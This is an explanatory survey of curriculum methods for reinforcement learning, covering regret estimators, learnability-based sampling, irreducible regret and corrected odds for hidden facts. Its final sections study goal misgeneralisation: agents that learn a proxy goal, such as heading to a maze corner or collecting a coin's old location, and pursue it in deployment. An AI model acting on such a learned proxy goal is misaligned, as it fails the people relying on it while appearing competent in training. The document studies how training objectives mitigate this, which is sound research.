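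The method assumes that a small edit usually changes regret only a little, so edited versions of a useful level are likely to be useful too. This can fail, since a single wall across the only route to the goal turns a level with high regret into one with none. But every edited level is scored before it enters the store, so a bad edit wastes one episode.

POET, an earlier evolutionary method for two-legged walking, used a worst-case objective with hand-set limits. It kept only terrains where the agent's return was between 50 and 300, which excluded hopelessly hard and trivial ones. ACCEL filters out such levels by estimated regret and needs no such limits. On extremely difficult terrain, its agents succeeded in 12% of attempts, compared with 1% for PLR. On mazes of 51 × 51 tiles, far larger than those in training, the success rates were 53% for ACCEL and 25% for PLR.

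The maze result has not held up well. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) reran both methods with half as many parallel simulations, and after the same number of updates ACCEL solved 20% of the large mazes and Robust PLR solved 19%. ACCEL's lead in walking was much clearer, with a mean success rate of 34% over six terrains, compared with 6% for Robust PLR.

### Twenty-five billion tasks

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, used replay on a far larger scale to train AdA, an agent that adapts to new tasks by trial and error. AdA acts in simulated 3D worlds where objects combine or disappear according to rules that may be hidden from it. It gets several tries at each task and remembers the earlier ones. The researchers generated 25 billion tasks in advance and expected most of them to be too hard or too easy to teach the agent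 anything.

Their version of Robust PLR kept a store of 1,000 tasks. With probability 0.2, the agent trained on a task drawn from the store. Otherwise the program scored a fresh task from the pool, which replaced the lowest-scoring stored task if its score was higher. The score was the average size of the TD error in the last try only. Errors in earlier tries are large because the agent is still exploring, which doesn't mean its policy is poor.

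The team compared replay with uniform sampling of tasks and with a filter that admitted a task only if AdA's results met several conditions, such as differing enough from those of a policy that did nothing. Replay and the filter both did much better than uniform sampling, and replay beat the filter, especially when the agent had many tries. The team ran each method only once, although they had seen little variation between training runs.

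The trained agent improved over repeated tries about as quickly as human players on 30 hand-designed tasks. The curriculum, the agent's memory architecture and its initial imitation of a smaller trained agent all contributed to this result. The team notes that TD errors typically grow as an agent earns more reward, so a high score based on them may partly reflect success.

### Two estimators and their errors

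Researchers have mostly used two other estimators, both from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. Positive value loss (PVL) is

(1/T) × sum over steps t of max(Aₜ, 0), where Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here T is the number of steps in the episode, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later errors count. Aₜ is positive when the episode went better than the agent predicted at step t, and PVL ignores the steps where it went worse. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) is

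(1/T) × sum over steps t of (Rmax − V(sₜ))

where Rmax is the highest total reward the agent has ever collected in that level. It stands in for the best achievable score, which PVL has no separate estimate of.

A simple case shows how PVL and MaxMC compare with true regret. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, with no discounting and λ = 1. The agent solves a level with probability p, and its value function predicts v throughout the episode. PVL is 1 − v when the agent succeeds and 0 when it fails, so it averages p(1 − v). After the agent's first success on the level, MaxMC is 1 − v. The true regret of a solvable level is 1 − p. If the predictions are accurate, so that v = p, MaxMC equals the regret and PVL equals p(1 − p).

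But an agent that sees only its surroundings may make the same prediction for many levels that look alike. The table assumes a prediction of 0.8 for all five levels.

| Level | Success rate | True regret | PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Rarely solved | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Solvable but never solved | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.80 |
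| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |

PVL ranks the solvable levels in reverse order of regret, and MaxMC gives the same score to every level the agent has solved at least once. Neither score distinguishes a solvable level that the agent hasn't solved from an impossible one.

Mead and colleagues add that PVL ignores results worse than the agent expected, which are the usual results on hard levels, and that MaxMC needs at least one good run, which is unlikely on the hardest levels. MaxMC as written also requires all the reward to arrive at the end of the episode, because Rmax counts reward from the whole episode while V(sₜ) predicts only the reward still to come. When rewards arrive throughout, *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* compares Rmax only with the prediction at the first step.

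### What the estimators select in practice

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked the estimators in JaxNav, a simulator where a robot steers around obstacles using laser distance readings. They had the best agent trained with PLR and MaxMC play randomly generated levels, then selected 2,500 of these levels, spread evenly over ten bins by success rate. The agent played the selected levels again, and they compared the estimators' scores for each level with its success rate p and with p(1 − p), which they call learnability.

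MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that mastered levels often scored as high as half-solved ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the cause is poor value prediction by an agent that sees little of its environment, as in the table above. They say the estimators track success rate instead of regret, which is a stronger claim than these correlations support. The levels the methods stored are better evidence, since the agents could already solve most of them.

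To test whether regret itself was the problem, they ranked levels by 1 − p and sampled only levels they knew were solvable, where 1 − p is close to the true regret. This method matched the best one in single-robot JaxNav. It did badly without the restriction, because impossible levels get the top score of 1. So regret works as an objective when it can be computed, and the difficulty is in estimating it.

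### Levels that the agent sometimes solves

Rutherford and colleagues replaced the regret estimators with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. This score can be read as the chance of a success to learn from, p, multiplied by the remaining room for improvement, 1 − p. It is also the variance of a pass-or-fail result. The score is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and 0 for levels that the agent always or never solves.

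Their method, sampling for learnability (SFL), works as follows with its default settings:

1. The program generates 5,000 random levels, and the agent plays each for 2,000 steps without learning.
2. The program calculates p for each level and stores the 1,000 levels with the highest p(1 − p).
3. For the next 50 updates, the agent trains on an equal mix of stored levels and new random ones.
4. The program discards the store and starts again.

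The table shows what each method's store contained, averaged over training.

| Method | Mean success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|
| PLR with PVL | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| SFL | 0.59 | 0.22 |

PLR and ACCEL also improved when they used learnability as their score, which supports the view that their original scores were limiting their performance. Excluding mastered and unsolved levels matters more than the exact shape of the score, though the shape also has an effect. Scoring all levels with p strictly between 0 and 1 equally did worse than SFL but still beat PLR and ACCEL. A score close to true regret, which favours levels the agent has barely begun to solve, matched SFL in JaxNav but did poorly on a set of grid puzzles.

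SFL has no minimax-regret guarantee. A solvable level that the agent never solves has the largest possible regret, 1, but a learnability of 0, so SFL does not prioritize it. Training could therefore settle on a policy that always fails such a level. SFL depends on random levels, or progress on related ones, for the agent to start solving some of these levels occasionally.

The screening episodes also take computing time. Rutherford and colleagues ran thousands of simulations in parallel on a graphics processor, so a JaxNav run took 46 minutes with SFL, 42 with PLR and 84 with Robust PLR. The extra episodes would take far longer on a slow simulator. The method as published also applies only to tasks with a clear success or failure and no randomness in the environment. For other tasks, Rutherford and colleagues suggest scoring each level by the variance of the rewards from repeated attempts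 at it.

### Testing on the worst fraction of levels

Researchers had usually tested these agents on a dozen or so hand-designed levels. Rutherford and colleagues object that these levels are chosen arbitrarily and are a poor measure of worst-case performance. They instead generate 10,000 random levels that are known to be solvable. The agent plays each level ten times, and the α% on which it does worst are selected. It then plays those levels again, and its score is the average success rate in the new episodes. This is the conditional value at risk from distributionally robust optimisation, applied to success rates.

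The second round matters because a low score can be bad luck. If an agent solved every level 90% of the time, it would still succeed in six or fewer of ten attempts on about 1.3% of them. The worst 1% of levels would therefore appear to have a success rate of at most 60%, and replaying those levels would correct this to 90%.

In single-robot JaxNav, all the methods performed about equally well on the full set of levels, but SFL did better on the worst fractions of levels. In the mazes, most methods also performed similarly on the hand-designed levels, and SFL was again significantly better on the worst fractions. SFL also beat the other methods with four robots, where PLR and ACCEL had failed to improve on domain randomisation.

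The test levels come from a random generator, so a level that needs walls on ten particular tiles would probably not occur among 10,000 of them. A good result therefore shows competence on the hardest of these random levels, which is weaker than showing that the largest regret over all possible levels is small.

### Better estimates in 2025 and 2026

Cho and colleagues kept ACCEL's loop but changed how it scores levels. They train a second network to predict what happens after each action and add its average error to PVL, because they reason that an agent can also fall short by misunderstanding how the environment works. A level gets a further bonus, called co-learnability, if the estimated difficulty of other levels falls right after the agent trains on it. The table gives mean success rates over 12 unfamiliar mazes, from ten runs of each method.

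| Method | After 10,000 updates | After 20,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Robust PLR | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| ACCEL | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| TRACED | 0.66 | not reported |

After 10,000 updates, TRACED performed as well as Robust PLR did after 20,000. Cho and colleagues stopped at 10,000 because the scores of both TRACED and ACCEL fluctuated in a longer run, so the table cannot show whether TRACED would keep its lead. In a separate comparison with five runs each, the full method scored 0.70, compared with 0.65 without the bonus and 0.40 without the prediction error, so the prediction error contributed more than the bonus. With four robots in JaxNav, TRACED performed about as well as SFL and better than Robust PLR over three runs, without separate screening episodes.

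Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction error stays high in random environments, however well the agent plays. The program may then favour unpredictable levels, as a worst-case objective favours noisy data.

Mead and colleagues base their estimate, maximised negative advantage, on the moments when an episode goes wrong. In a deterministic environment, an agent that has reached a state could reach it again by repeating its actions. The best achievable score is therefore at least the reward collected on the way there plus the value of carrying on from that state. Leaving out discounting,

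regret ≥ max over steps t of (reward collected before t + V(sₜ)) − V(s₀)

Suppose an agent predicts 0.3 at the start, 0.8 when it sees an open corridor and 0.4 after a wrong turn, and then fails. The bound gives a regret of at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. With λ = 1, PVL gives 0 for the same episode because the outcome was worse than every prediction.

The bound holds only for true values. A learned value function can overrate a state, so Mead and colleagues look a limited number of steps ahead and average over different limits. They also compare the best prediction with how the episode continued, instead of relying only on the prediction at the start. Overrated states can still make an impossible level look valuable, so they don't credit levels the agent has never solved.

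The estimate matters most for programs that learn to build levels, since their training pushes them toward whatever levels score highly. Mead and colleagues found that level builders did poorly when trained directly on PVL or MaxMC. Their generator builds a level while the agent explores it. Because these scores are all averages over the steps of an episode, each building decision can be rewarded with the part of the average that comes from the steps between it and the next decision.

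Other researchers have changed where the levels come from but kept PLR's way of choosing among them. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains agents in worlds generated by a learned model and scores the worlds by TD error. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses PLR's mixture of score and time since the last visit to choose among worlds written as program code. A wider range of worlds does not make the scores more accurate. If the scores mostly select levels the agent has mastered, it gets little practice in the rare situations that can determine which goal it learns.

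### Ordering problems for language models

The same scores can rank the mathematics problems a language model trains on, because a problem with a checkable answer is like a level with a pass-or-fail result. In common reinforcement-learning methods, the model attempts a problem several times and learns from the differences between its successes and failures. If all attempts succeed or all fail, it learns nothing. With four attempts, this happens 12.5% of the time when the model's success rate p is 0.5, and 81% of the time when p is 0.05 or 0.95. Favouring problems with a high p(1 − p) therefore also reduces the computation spent on attempts the model can't learn from.

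Two 2026 systems described earlier come close to this rule. In SPADE, where a model writes its own training environments, Liu and colleagues reward environments that the model solves 40% to 60% of the time. Learnability is between 0.24 and 0.25 in that range and falls to 0.16 at success rates of 20% and 80%. Panaganti and colleagues calculated that the number of attempts at each problem should be proportional to the square root of the variance. If the only variance is between passing and failing, this is the square root of learnability, and a problem with p = 0.5 should get five attempts for every three at a problem with p = 0.1.

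Attempts by a large model take a lot of compute, so it is better to estimate p from the training attempts than to screen thousands of problems as SFL does. But four attempts give only a coarse estimate. The model will usually fail all four on a problem that it solves 5% of the time, and if the problem is then dropped as unsolvable, the mistake will never be found. PLR guards against this by returning to levels it has not visited for a while.

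The scores differ most on problems the model never solves. Group DRO gives these problems the most weight, which wastes training if a problem is impossible because its answer key is wrong. Learnability is 0 for all of them, including those that are hard but fair. The hints in SPADE can distinguish the hard problems from the impossible ones. If a model always fails a problem alone but solves it half the time with a hint, the problem has a learnability of 0 but an estimated regret of 0.5.

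## Levels whose regret cannot be reduced

Beukman and colleagues describe a fault in regret-based training that persists even with exact regret values for every level. It arises when two levels look identical to the agent but require different actions.

### Two mazes that look the same

Their example uses two T-mazes, where the agent turns left or right at a junction. The goal is on the left in one maze and on the right in the other, and the agent cannot see it. Reaching the goal earns 1 and turning the wrong way earns −1, so the best achievable score in each maze is 1. If the agent turns left with probability p, its regret is 2(1 − p) when the goal is on the left and 2p when it is on the right. These regrets add up to 2, so the larger is always at least 1, and it equals 1 only when p = 1/2.

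The adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0. The agent's regret there is at most 0.9, and a single policy could reduce it to zero in all of them. But regret in the T-mazes is 1.0, so an adversary that maximises regret ends up choosing each T-maze half the time and never choosing ordinary mazes. Against that mixture, turning left, turning right and guessing all earn 0 on average, so the agent has nothing to learn. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

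*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) splits the expected regret over any mixture of levels into two parts:

- The removable part is the best average score that one policy can reach on the mixture, minus the agent's average score.
- The irreducible part is the average of the best scores in the separate levels, minus the best average score that one policy can reach on the mixture.

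For the T-mazes, the removable part is 0 − 0 = 0 and the irreducible part is 1 − 0 = 1. For ordinary mazes that the agent always fails, the removable part is 0.9 and the irreducible part is 0. The adversary's reward is the sum of the two parts, but only the removable part measures how much training could improve the agent.

*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that irreducible regret is zero exactly when some action is best in all the situations that the agent cannot tell apart. Uncertainty about the level is therefore not enough to create irreducible regret. If both T-mazes had the goal on the left and differed only in the colour of a hidden wall, the agent could not distinguish them but would have no regret if it turned left.

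### A bound on the largest regret only

PAIRED's equilibrium theorem still holds here, since an agent that turns left or right with equal probability in the T-mazes has the smallest possible worst-case regret. But one such agent might solve every ordinary maze while another stands still in all of them. Both have a worst-case regret of 1.0, so the criterion ranks them equally, and which one training produces depends on chance and the network's initial weights.

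Irreducible regret therefore sets a threshold, and the adversary has no incentive to train the agent on levels where its regret is lower. If ordinary mazes were worth 3 instead of 0.9, the adversary would offer them at first, but it could stop once the agent solved them two times in three. Multiplying the T-maze rewards by ten would raise the threshold from 1 to 10.

An adversary that spreads its choices across levels reduces the problem. Monette and colleagues add an entropy bonus of strength α, which makes the adversary's best weight for each level proportional to e^(regret/α), apart from a minimum weight. An unsolved maze with a regret of 0.9 then gets 37% of a T-maze's weight at α = 0.1, but only 0.005% at α = 0.01. Beukman and colleagues accept that a stronger entropy bonus would help, but the program would still spend much of its training on levels from which it can learn nothing.

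Replacing regret with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, does not solve the problem either. An agent that guesses succeeds half the time in each T-maze, so both mazes get the highest possible score, 0.25. Rutherford and colleagues' method still keeps ordinary mazes in training, because half of its levels are new random ones.

### Solving the game again on the remaining levels

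Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter criterion, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. It depends on the agent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. The procedure is as follows:

1. Solve the ordinary minimax-regret game, which gives a policy and the adversary's mixture of levels.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour on every history that can occur when it plays the levels in that mixture.
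3. Remove those levels and solve the game again on the rest, letting the policy change only on other histories.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the adversary has used every level.

In the example, the agent learns in the first round to turn left or right with equal probability in the T-mazes. The ordinary mazes look different from the start, so the agent is free to learn them in the second round, and its regret on them can fall to zero.

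Beukman and colleagues prove that each new round leaves the regret on earlier levels unchanged and never raises the largest regret among the remaining levels. The agent can always keep its previous policy, so solving the new game cannot make it worse off. The final policy therefore minimises worst-case regret over all levels. It may not minimise worst-case regret over the remaining levels alone, because it cannot change its behaviour on histories they share with earlier levels.

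Two simpler repairs fail. The first requires the policy, after each history, to have the smallest possible worst-case regret over the levels still possible. This fails when two levels look the same at first, need different first moves, and become distinguishable only afterwards. Once the agent knows which level it is in, it meets the requirement only if it has already made that level's first move, and no policy can do that in both levels.

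The other repair would measure regret only from the current moment onwards. Suppose an agent must bet $100 on which of two levels it is in, after seeing a clue that is right 99% of the time. Betting on the clue wins $98 on average in either level, so its largest regret is $2. But both levels are still possible after the agent sees the clue, so minimising the largest regret from then on, without considering how likely each level is, means tossing a coin. This has a regret of $100 in the original game. The level-perfect criterion avoids this reversal because it changes behaviour only on histories that the earlier solutions never produce.

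### ReMiDi

Beukman and colleagues built a proof-of-concept algorithm, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), on top of Robust PLR. It fills a store with high-regret levels, trains the agent on them for a fixed time, and then starts another store. Before adding a level to a new store, it repeats the agent's actions in every level of the earlier stores and compares the observations. If the observations match those from an earlier level for the whole episode, it rejects the new level. Otherwise the agent learns only from the part of the episode after the observations diverge.

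"Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design" compares ReMiDi with Robust PLR, giving both methods the exact regret where it can be calculated. When half the randomly generated levels were T-mazes, Robust PLR ended up replaying almost nothing else and did poorly on unfamiliar ordinary mazes. ReMiDi trained on T-mazes at first and then moved on, and it solved more of the test mazes. In another experiment, the adversary could blindfold the agent. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on blindfolded levels, but its agents solved many test mazes, so stagnation did not always ruin performance.

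The clearest case was a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. A correct pull earned 1 and a wrong one −1, but both amounts were ten times larger on levels that hid the answer. Random guessing on those levels has a regret of about 19.7, while regret on a level that shows the answer cannot exceed 2. Agents trained with ReMiDi and Robust PLR both found the hidden lever about one time in 64, the best possible rate, so both had the smallest possible worst-case regret. When the answer was visible, however, ReMiDi's agents always pulled the right lever, while Robust PLR's had learned an effectively random policy.

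The last experiment used simulated robots. On some levels the robot had to walk while the program distorted its movements. On others it had to guess a hidden action for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table gives mean scores for ordinary walking after training, over ten runs. The worst-case method is Robust PLR, modified to prioritize levels with low scores instead of high regret.

| Robot | Robust PLR | Worst-case method | ReMiDi |
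|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

These environments were built to have large irreducible regret. Beukman and colleagues say that irreducible regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because a single policy could do well on every level and the usual estimators do not measure true regret. But inaccurate estimators do not reliably prevent the problem. If the agent predicts a score of 0 in a T-maze and wins half the time, positive value loss averages 0.5, compared with 0 for an ordinary maze that it never solves.

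Scaling ReMiDi up is difficult. Its guarantee requires an equilibrium in every round, and there could be as many rounds as levels. The maze experiments used four stores and a fixed training time for each. The method can compare histories exactly only in deterministic environments where the program can replay the agent's actions. In other environments, it would need a learned model of how likely each history is on the earlier levels. ReMiDi also uses a single network, so learning new levels can change behaviour from earlier rounds that was supposed to stay fixed.

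### Wrong odds about unseen facts

A curriculum can also mislead an agent without excluding any level. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that cannot see ice on the road. If the curriculum includes many icy roads because they are difficult, the car learns to expect ice and drives slowly even in fair weather.

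After a history h, the average-case value of a policy is the sum over levels of

P(level | h) × expected score in that level after h

where P(level | h) is proportional to the level's frequency times the probability of h in that level. If h reveals the level, the frequencies cancel out and a skewed curriculum does no harm, as long as every level still occurs. If a relevant fact stays hidden, the agent learns to act on the curriculum's odds.

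Jiang and colleagues tested this with an agent that had to get through up to eight rooms and then eat either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit was correct on each level, and the agent could not tell which. The apple was correct 70% of the time and gave a reward of 3, while the banana gave 10. Always choosing the banana therefore gives a higher average reward (3.0) than always choosing the apple (2.1). But if the apple is correct on more than 10/13 (about 77%) of the training levels, always choosing the apple is better.

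Minimax regret leads the adversary to that tipping point. This least favourable distribution makes the apple correct on 10/13 of levels, and small shifts in the curriculum can reverse the best choice. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret picks the banana with probability 10/13, which gives a regret of about 2.31 whichever fruit is correct. In the experiment, Robust PLR's curriculum swung back and forth, and its agents did worse than those trained on random levels.

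One remedy is to draw the hidden fact at its true frequency and let the curriculum choose everything else. This worked for the fruit, where the hidden fact affects only the final reward. It works less well for ice, because the agent gets little practice in rare conditions. In a racing game, Jiang and colleagues gave each track its own ice rate and put ice on each tile with that probability. They drew the rates from a distribution with a mean of 6.25%, in which only about one rate in 2,100 is above 40%.

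Their method, SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), lets the curriculum choose icy tracks but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It calculates the odds of ice ahead from the true distribution and the tiles the car has already crossed.
2. It copies the car's exact physical state into a second simulator and redraws the ice ahead according to those odds.
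3. It applies the agent's action there, and the policy learns from the result.

For example, if 4 of the first 20 tiles are icy, the estimated rate of ice on the remaining tiles is (1 + 4)/(16 + 20), or about 14%, even if the curriculum has chosen a track with 60% ice. The agent therefore practises on ice without learning to expect more of it than the evidence supports.

The table gives average scores on Formula One tracks after training, from ten runs.

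| Ice on test tracks | Random levels | Robust PLR | Robust PLR, ice at true frequency | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did clearly better on very icy tracks and lost almost no performance under the true distribution. Plain Robust PLR did worst everywhere because it showed the agent less ice than the other methods did, not because it made the agent too cautious. It probably showed less ice because scores are higher on dry tracks, which leaves more room for regret.

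Jiang and colleagues also prove that if training comes within ε of the best corrected score on the levels with the highest regret, the policy is within ε of the best on every level that can occur. Training directly on the true distribution guarantees only that the average is within ε, so the shortfall on a level with probability 0.01 could be as large as 100ε.

### Where the odds come from

Under minimax regret, the agent's guess between levels that look the same is a best response to the least favourable distribution over levels, rather than to the frequencies met in use. Beukman and colleagues prove that the level-perfect policy, in every situation it can reach, acts as if it held some belief about the level and updated it by Bayes' rule. This belief also comes from the adversary's mixtures. If the goal were on the left in 90% of the T-mazes met in use, always turning left would average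 0.8, while the level-perfect policy would still turn left or right with equal probability and average 0.

A designer with reliable frequencies for such hidden facts therefore has good reason to use them. SAMPLR requires these frequencies, or estimates of them from samples, and a simulator that the program can reset to any state. But always eating the banana has a regret of 3 when the apple is correct, compared with 2.31 for the minimax-regret policy, so a designer who doubts the 70% figure may prefer to randomise.

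Correcting the odds does not fix stagnation either, because SAMPLR's analysis assumes that every level that can occur in use also occurs in training. Beukman and colleagues point out that a regret-maximising adversary can violate this assumption by choosing only levels whose regret cannot be reduced.

Even with the right frequencies, a curriculum can mislead an agent if it breaks the link between a hidden fact and its visible sign. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) uses a game where pushing a box to the goal earns 10 if the box is yellow and −10 if it is blue. A hidden factor determines both the colour and the reward, and it makes the box blue three times in four. Suppose the curriculum paints every box yellow to make the task easier. The hidden factor still sets the reward, so pushing a yellow box now earns 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5 on average, and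 the agent learns never to push. Agents trained with four existing curriculum methods, including PLR, failed to learn to push the yellow box to the goal. The paper provides a test, based on a diagram of which variables influence which, for whether a curriculum can safely change a feature. In this game, the test permits changes to the starting positions but not to the colour.

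## Rare training situations and the goal an agent learns

A curriculum that makes every box yellow removes the evidence an agent needs. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from an unaltered training distribution if the situations that would correct it are very rare.

Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Going to the corner then earns almost the same reward as going to the cheese. When the cheese is somewhere else, a mouse that has learned to go to the corner still navigates the maze skilfully but ends up in the wrong place. It behaves as if it had a proxy goal, which leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not in some new situations. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

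Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define goal misgeneralization by two conditions. Under the training distributions, the agent scores as high as possible on the training reward. Under some new distributions, it scores as high as possible on a different reward and very badly on the training reward. A mouse that gets lost in unfamiliar mazes does not meet the second condition, because it is incompetent at every goal.

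The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which the developer or user gives the system an imperfect stand-in for the intended goal. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward can be correct in every training level. In the report's example, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

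### Levels that separate the two goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied whether the training objective affects this risk. They sort levels by comparing the intended goal with a proxy goal:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. Mazes with the cheese in the corner are of this kind.
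- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal scores more than C below the best achievable score for the intended goal.

Training in a non-distinguishing level never penalises a policy for pursuing the proxy goal perfectly, so such levels cannot correct the mouse. A maze where walls cut off the cheese is also non-distinguishing, because every policy scores zero there. When C is above zero, some levels belong to neither class, because pursuing the proxy goal in them may lower the score slightly, but never by more than C.

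A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets in deployment are C-distinguishing. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### A small shortfall on average

Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider all policies whose average training score is within ε of the best. With scores scaled between 0 and 1, they prove that if α is at most ε, one of these policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and has an average score there more than β × C below the best.

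The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the proxy goal in every level and, in the distinguishing levels, does so in a way that loses more than C. It loses nothing in the other training levels, because any optimal policy for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal there. It loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its training average is at most α below the best. In use, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

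Suppose α = 0.005, ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.5. The corner policy's training average is at most 0.005 below the best, which is within the margin of 0.01. But in deployment the cheese is never in the corner, so the policy falls more than 0.5 below the best.

The condition that α is at most ε is stricter than necessary. If the corner policy loses exactly 0.6 in each distinguishing level, its training shortfall is 0.6α, which stays within 0.01 until α reaches about 1.7%.

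Average-case training can exclude the corner policy if distinguishing levels are common enough or optimisation is close enough to perfect. A policy that loses more than 0.5 in every distinguishing level has a training shortfall above 0.5α. If training gets within ε = 0.01 of the best average, a 2% share of distinguishing levels is enough to exclude the policy. If the share is only 0.5% (α = 0.005), training has to get within 0.0025. Perfect optimisation would exclude it at any positive α, so the average-case objective does favour the cheese over the corner, but imperfect training can miss the difference when α is small.

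The theorem shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible. The policy that always finds the cheese is also within the margin, and the theorem does not predict which policy training will produce.

### What a small worst-case regret rules out

The second theorem uses the largest regret over all levels instead of the average. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its average score is within ε of the best under every distribution over those levels, including the one the agent meets in deployment.

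The proof relies on the agent seeing the whole level. A single policy can then act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every level, so its average regret is also at most ε.

With the numbers above, the corner policy's regret is more than 0.5 in every distinguishing level, so it cannot be within 0.01 of the smallest worst-case regret, however rare those levels are in training. Policies within that margin lose at most 0.01 on average in use. The bound does not depend on α or the proxy goal, so the designer does not need to know which wrong goal to guard against. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best under every possible distribution must be within ε of minimax regret.

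An imperfect adversary weakens the bound by the amount of regret it misses. If it always finds levels whose regret is within 0.05 of the highest, the agent may fall 0.06 short in deployment. If it never finds a maze with the cheese outside the corner, it misses all of the corner policy's regret, and the bound allows a shortfall of more than 0.5.

The guarantee also weakens if the agent cannot see the whole level, because some regret may then be unavoidable. The bound on the shortfall in use becomes ε plus the difference between the smallest achievable worst-case regret and the smallest regret possible in use. Suppose the mouse cannot tell some levels apart and cannot get its regret on them below 0.5, but in use it can always see the cheese, so the best policy has no regret. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.51. A mouse that guesses in the look-alike levels and otherwise goes to the corner, with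 a regret of 0.505 each time, then satisfies the minimax-regret criterion. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement like the level-perfect criterion of Beukman and colleagues, which would keep training the mouse on the mazes where the cheese is visible.

Both theorems use a margin ε, but a given margin is much harder to reach for the largest regret than for the average. An average margin of 0.01 allows total failure in 1% of levels, while a worst-case margin of 0.01 limits regret to 0.01 in every level. The mazes in the experiments have 169 tiles, which gives about 7 × 10⁵⁰ possible arrangements of walls alone. If training only reduces the largest regret to 0.6, the worst-case theorem allows a loss of 0.6 in use, and the corner policy is acceptable again.

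It is also harder to check, because a sample of random levels can miss the worst ones. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a real training run until the run comes close to solving the minimax-regret problem, so the experiments are necessary.

### Three grid-worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small environments based on those Langosco and colleagues used in 2022 to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation. In each, a mouse moves through a 13 × 13-tile maze for at most 128 steps and sees the whole maze.

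| Environment | Reward | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 1 for reaching the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | 1 for reaching the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | 1 for each chest opened, which uses up a key | Collect keys for their own sake | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

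The classification is approximate because a few mazes of the last kind are not distinguishing, for example when the cheese is out of reach. In Keys and Chests, an agent that overvalues keys can do well when keys are scarce, because it needs almost all of them. When keys are plentiful, it wastes time collecting keys it will never use.

The researchers mixed the two kinds of level, with distinguishing levels making up a share between 0.00001 and 0.1, and also tried shares of 0 and 1. They compared domain randomisation, which trains on the mixture as it stands, with Robust PLR and ACCEL, which select levels by regret. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could change walls and starting positions but could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. The researchers estimated regret by subtracting the agent's latest average score from either the best possible score in that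 maze, which a program calculated exactly, or the highest score the agent had achieved there.

Agents trained with domain randomisation needed about 10% distinguishing levels in training to generalise correctly in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. With fewer, they still did well in non-distinguishing levels, but in distinguishing levels they scored poorly on the true reward and well on the proxy goal, which was never rewarded in training. This indicates that they had learned the wrong goal rather than lost skill.

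A threshold of 10% is high. If just under 10% of training levels are distinguishing, a corner policy that loses 0.5 in each of them would fall almost 0.05 short of the best training average. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to prevent the problem in their coin game, but they did not test smaller positive shares.

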